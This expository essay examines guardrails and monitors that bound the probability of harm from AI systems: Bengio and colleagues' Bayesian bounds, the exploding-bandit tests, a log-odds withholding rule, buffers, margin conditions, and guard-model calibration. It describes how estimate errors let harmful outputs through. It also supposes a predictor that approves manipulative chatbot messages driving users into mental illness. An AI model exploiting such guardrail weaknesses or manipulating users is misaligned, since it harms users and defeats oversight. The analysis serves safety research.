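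A simpler guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm. With independent data from a fixed distribution, that theory eventually stops understating the risk, but the result gives no estimate of how much data this takes.

Both guarantees fail if the true theory is not on the list. A long list also makes the first guardrail very cautious. With 1,024 equally likely theories and β = 5%, θ must be below 0.00005, so a theory with 0.005% of the total weight can block an action.

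### Exploding bandits

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails in a game with ten slot-machine arms. Each arm has ten random yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of listed features it has, and each reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. There are 1,024 possible lists, few enough to calculate the weights exactly.

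If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. Pulling an arm whose average reward equals the threshold causes an explosion half the time, and pulling one whose average is two units lower causes an explosion 2.3% of the time. A guardrail blocks every arm whose estimated chance of causing an explosion is above a cutoff.

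The results cover 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps. With θ close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every arm, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With θ close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and deaths were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like the weighted average, which led to no deaths at low cutoffs and many at higher ones. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities had a high death rate at a cutoff of 10%, since a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

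In a separate test without a guardrail, the researchers compared the pessimistic estimates with the true risks. The theory gives no guarantee in this game for θ above about 0.001, yet the estimates were at or above the true risk more often than the theory required. But when θ was large, the estimates for actions with a true risk of 50% were usually too low. The overestimates came mainly from less dangerous actions, so the overall rate was a poor measure of how accurate the estimates were where a mistake would do the most harm.

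The bounds also assume exact posterior weights, which nobody can calculate for a realistic set of theories, so a neural network would have to approximate them. The 2024 paper leaves open how to correct for the network's errors and how to stop an agent from exploiting them. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio expects more computing power to help, because approximating the posterior for a fixed dataset requires more computation but no additional data.

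### Withholding answers by log-odds

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper addresses approximation error. It describes Scientist AI, a design from the nonprofit LawZero. The design centres on a predictor trained to approximate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language.

The predictor can estimate a probability directly or by averaging over intermediate statements that another model proposes. If the training succeeds, both methods give the same result. *Latent Coherence* (2026) investigates whether current language models are this consistent without such training. It points out that an inconsistent predictor's answer depends on how someone breaks down the question. A guardrail could then allow or block the same action depending on the breakdown.

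The guardrail compares the predicted probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if the system withholds it. It converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by at least a.

With a = 0.69, the guardrail withholds any answer that at least doubles the odds of harm. Doubling the odds adds 0.01 percentage points if the risk without the answer is 0.01%, and 8.2 points if it is 10%. In the cost-loss model, where a needless block costs b and harm costs L, the cutoff would be an increase in probability of b/L in both cases. Unless the designer adjusts a, the guardrail is therefore stricter about rare harms than about common ones.

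When the risk without an answer is known and the same for every query, a cutoff a on the increase in log-odds is equivalent to a cutoff c on the probability of harm. For example, with a risk of 0.5% and a = 0.69, c is just under 1%. The earlier bounds then apply if c matches the costs. When the risk without an answer varies between queries, a margin condition has to limit how often the true increase in log-odds is close to a.

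Near a probability p, an error of e in log-odds is an error of about p(1 − p)·e in probability, which is at most e/4. An error of 0.1 in log-odds is therefore about 2.5 percentage points when p is 50% but only 0.1 points when p is 1%.

In the reverse conversion, a small error in probability can become a large error in log-odds when the harm is rare. If the posterior probability is 0.01% and the estimate is within 0.1 points of it, the estimate may be as high as 0.11%, an error of 2.4 in log-odds. Estimates near zero can produce even larger errors. The paper keeps the log-odds finite by replacing extreme probabilities with a fixed minimum or maximum, but with a minimum of one in a million, an error of 0.1 points can still change the log-odds by 6.9.

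Under the paper's accuracy assumption, Assumption 4.13, the share of queries with a probability error above δ goes to zero as training continues, for some δ that also shrinks to zero. For a guardrail that uses log-odds, this gives useful protection only once δ is much smaller than the probability of harm.

### What a margin condition adds

Claim 4.18 of the paper uses a buffer to allow for the remaining error in the estimated probability of harm. Suppose this error exceeds δ on at most a share β of queries. If the guardrail releases an answer only when the estimate is below c − δ, the posterior probability is below c for every released answer, except possibly on those queries. Neither the assumption nor the claim uses a margin condition, so the buffer works however the probabilities are distributed. The claim does not quantify the loss from the remaining errors or from the buffer.

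A margin condition limits both costs. For now, treat the posterior as the true probability, and consider a rule without a buffer. The earlier bound for estimates with a few exceptions then applies, with β as the share of exceptions. Rounding the cost of each exception up to L gives

excess risk / L ≤ C₀·δ^(1+α) + β.

Without a margin condition, the first term is δ. The table shows both bounds.

| Margin condition | δ | β | Loss from errors up to δ | Loss from larger errors | Bound, in units of L |
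|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| α = 1, C₀ = 2 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.0012 |
| α = 1, C₀ = 2 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000002 | 0.001 | 0.0010 |
| α = 1, C₀ = 2 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |

Under the margin condition, rare large errors (the β term) account for five sixths of the bound in the second row. Making β ten times smaller therefore reduces the bound to a quarter of its value, while making δ ten times smaller barely lowers it. Even the strong margin condition, under which small errors cause no wrong decisions, would leave the β term unchanged.

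At low cutoffs, the bound is useful only if β is very small. Blocking every query has an excess risk of at most c·L, so β must be well below c. If a harm is so severe that the cutoff is one in a million, large errors must affect well under one query in a million.

β is a share of all queries, and dangerous queries may be rare. If one query in a thousand is dangerous, β = 0.001 allows the predictor to underestimate the risk of every dangerous query. If the guardrail releases only 2% of answers, the same β allows large errors in 5% of the releases. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the predictor may be overconfident on some rare queries.

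The prior and the data completely determine the posterior, which gives it an advantage over η. In principle, developers could spend much more computation on a random sample of queries to calculate their posterior probabilities more accurately, then use these to estimate both β and the share of queries near the cutoff without waiting for any harm to occur. The sample would have to be large, because it takes about 3,000 queries without a large error to conclude with 95% confidence that β is below 0.001.

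### The price of a buffer

As in the planner's case, a buffer of δ can needlessly block queries with probabilities as low as c − 2δ, losing up to 2δ·L on each. The margin condition limits the share of such queries to C₀·(2δ)^α.

With δ = 0.01, α = 1 and C₀ = 2, the buffer needlessly blocks at most 4% of queries, and these blocks add at most 0.0008·L of excess risk. Without the buffer, the bound for errors of this size is 0.0002·L. The buffer makes the worst-case bound four times as large, but the only mistakes left are needless blocks. The buffer is worthwhile if L may be too low, or if someone requires a limit on the risk of every release. If the loss values are right and only the average loss matters, it isn't worth having, because a needless block adds as much expected loss as a wrongful release at the same distance from the cutoff.

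A low cutoff leaves little room for a buffer. At c = 1%, a buffer of one percentage point blocks everything, and a buffer of half a point may block queries with almost no risk. In the earlier example, where 90% of cases are spread evenly between 0 and 2%, a buffer of 0.1 points may needlessly block 9% of all cases, raising the average loss by up to 0.009 per case when L = 100.

Developers can measure the number of extra blocks without knowing the outcomes, by counting the queries with estimates between c − δ and c. They cannot tell from this count how many large errors remain. For example, a query with a 30% risk and an estimate of 0.5% passes a 1% cutoff with or without a buffer of 0.1 points.

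### The posterior and the true risk

An estimate can match the posterior exactly and still differ from the true risk (see the first section). In the example with theories A and B, a perfect predictor outputs a risk of 1.6%, so a guardrail with a 2% cutoff and a buffer of 0.1 points allows the action even if B is true. More computation does not help, because only further data can show which theory is right.

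The 2026 paper explicitly leaves open whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards. If the posterior were always within γ of η, we could replace δ with δ + γ in the bounds. But Barber's results show that establishing such a γ would require assumptions about η.

The pessimistic guardrail of 2024 does block the action, because it uses B's 30%. It protects against missing data but assumes exact weights. The buffer covers approximation error but not missing data, so one could combine the two by adding a buffer to the pessimistic estimate. However, the predictor would then have to be accurate about individual theories as well as their average, and according to Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper, identifying the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior. The combined guardrail would also be more cautious than either one alone.

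### Errors that would have to be coordinated

The excess-risk bounds hold even for the most harmful arrangement of errors of a given size. The 2026 paper's main safety theorem concerns how likely training is to produce a harmful arrangement.

The theorem sorts all possible predictors into bands with nearly the same training loss. A predictor is dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit over the whole deployment. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and K the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Then

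probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ K·R.

The proof only averages over the bands, so the result depends on the arguments that R and K are small. For R, the paper gives the example of a chatbot that gradually causes severe mental illness in 100 healthy users. The guardrail would have to wrongly approve perhaps 100 critical messages per user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 10^(−20,000). The paper argues that K is small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its predictions, and so does not directly favour dangerous predictors.

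Bengio and colleagues assume independence only to give a sense of scale. Without it, R could be much larger. A predictor that underrates one general kind of manipulation might make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason, and up to 1% of predictors could have that flaw.

A formula in the paper's appendix shows how much depends on the number of independent errors. Suppose the errors point in a random direction in d dimensions, m of which matter for the harm. On average, those m dimensions contain a share m/d of the total squared error. The chance that they contain a share of v or more, for v above m/d, is at most

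exp(−(d/2)·KL(v‖m/d)),

where KL is the divergence used earlier for log loss. With d = 1,000,000 and m = 10,000, the average share is 1%, and the chance of 2% or more is below 10^(−849). With d = 100 and m = 1, the average share is also 1%, but the bound is 0.82. A neural network's errors on similar queries tend to be related, so the effective d may be far smaller than the number of queries. The paper itself warns that the argument weakens if the harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss hardly penalises.

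Still, the argument is right about a weakness of worst-case bounds. In the running example, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 flips 10.6% of decisions only if every error near the cutoff is in the harmful direction. With 10,000 independent errors, each equally likely to be in either direction, the probability of this is 2^(−10,000).

If a single wrongful release is enough to cause the harm, uncoordinated errors can cause it, since about half of random errors are in the wrong direction. The paper restricts its argument to harms that require many coordinated mistakes or very large ones, and does not address honest, uncoordinated mistakes. The excess-risk bounds do cover those mistakes, provided someone can justify δ and β.

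Nobody can currently calculate K or R for a real system. The paper proposes searching for dangerous predictors within narrow loss bands. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but the search could not prove that claim.

### Many decisions in a row

The excess-risk bounds apply to each decision, and expected losses add up even if the errors are correlated. With a bound of 0.0012·L per decision, the expected extra loss over a thousand decisions could reach 1.2·L. Risk also accumulates across releases that the cutoff correctly allows. A 1% cutoff allows a hundred independent releases with a 0.9% risk each, but the chance that at least one causes harm is about 60%.

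The two meanings of β have different consequences for repeated decisions. In the 2026 claim, β limits the share of queries with large errors, so at β = 0.001 a thousand queries may include one such error on average. In the 2024 bound, β limits the chance that the data make the whole calculation wrong. The bound holds for all thousand decisions unless that happens, in which case it may fail for many of them.

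Bengio and colleagues therefore also require the guardrail to keep the total increase in the log-odds of harm over the whole deployment within a fixed budget, even with the exact posterior. The cutoff for single answers does not guarantee this. If 100 releases each add 0.05 to the log-odds and the increases accumulate, the total increase is 5, which raises a risk from 0.01% to 1.5%.

Dividing a budget among many releases requires very accurate estimates. A budget of 0.7 over 100 releases allows 0.007 for each. At a risk of 0.01%, that lets the probability rise by 0.0000007, so the predictor would have to detect differences of less than one in a million. According to the paper, a real deployment could use either a fixed allowance per release or a running budget, but would first have to establish how the effects of single releases combine.

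Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues avoid this problem in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) by calibrating on whole sequences. Their monitor applies one cutoff to a guard model's score at every step of a text or conversation and raises an alarm the first time the score crosses it. They use labeled examples to choose a cutoff that keeps the share of safe sequences that trigger an alarm below a target on average. They can instead choose the cutoff to limit the share of harmful sequences the monitor misses.

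If the monitor makes k errors on n examples of the relevant kind, the cutoff is acceptable when (k + 1)/(n + 1) is at most the target. A target of 0.1% for missed harms therefore requires at least 999 harmful examples, even if the monitor catches all of them. The guarantee doesn't require accurate probabilities or a margin condition, but it holds only on average over sequences like those in the calibration data.

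A weak score also limits what calibration can achieve. Schirmer and colleagues used scores from Llama Guard, a popular guard model, to monitor conversations in which people had tried to get harmful answers from a language model. Their monitors kept false alarms within the target but caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations.

### Guard models with scores near zero and one

Some guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while others produce a score directly. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) compared a reasoning guard with a direct one that judges text and images. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. At first sight this resembles the strong margin condition, since almost no score is close to any cutoff in between.

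But the margin condition concerns the true probabilities, and the scores cannot be accurate estimates of them. If they were, the guard would almost never be wrong. Yet its F1 score, which reflects both missed harms and false alarms, averaged about 77% on harmful responses, or roughly six errors for every ten it correctly flagged.

The reasoning guard writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and its score is the probability it then assigns to that verdict. The reasoning has probably already settled the verdict. When Na had the guard reason about the same case again, two attempts gave different verdicts in 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. Since nearly all scores are extreme, in many of these cases the guard must have put the probability of harm near 1 on one attempt and near 0 on the other.

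Multiplying a model's log-odds by a large constant also makes its moderate scores extreme. A factor of ten turns a score of 60% into 98% and one of 40% into 2%, without changing any true probability.

Extreme scores also make it hard to choose a suitable cutoff. When Na allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless cases, the reasoning guard's recall (the share of harmful cases it catches) fell to about a tenth of what it had been. The direct guard's scores were more useful. They differed from the observed frequencies by 4.3 percentage points on average, and a simple rescaling reduced this gap to 1.5 points, which is still larger than a 1% cutoff.

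The direct guard also made more mistakes where it was less confident. Its error rate was 17.2% on all cases and 5.5% on those left after it passed on the less confident half for further review, which implies an error rate of about 29% on the half it passed on. This is good evidence that the score can select cases for review. But the benchmarks give a single label for each response, so they do not show how many true probabilities lie close to a cutoff. Na also tested only one reasoning guard on one family of benchmarks, so other guards may behave differently.

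Na also ran the direct guard after every sentence of an answer, with a cutoff of 1/2. It stopped 95% of harmful answers before they were complete, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. Ten independent checks, each with a false-alarm rate of only 3.3%, would interrupt about the same share of harmless answers.
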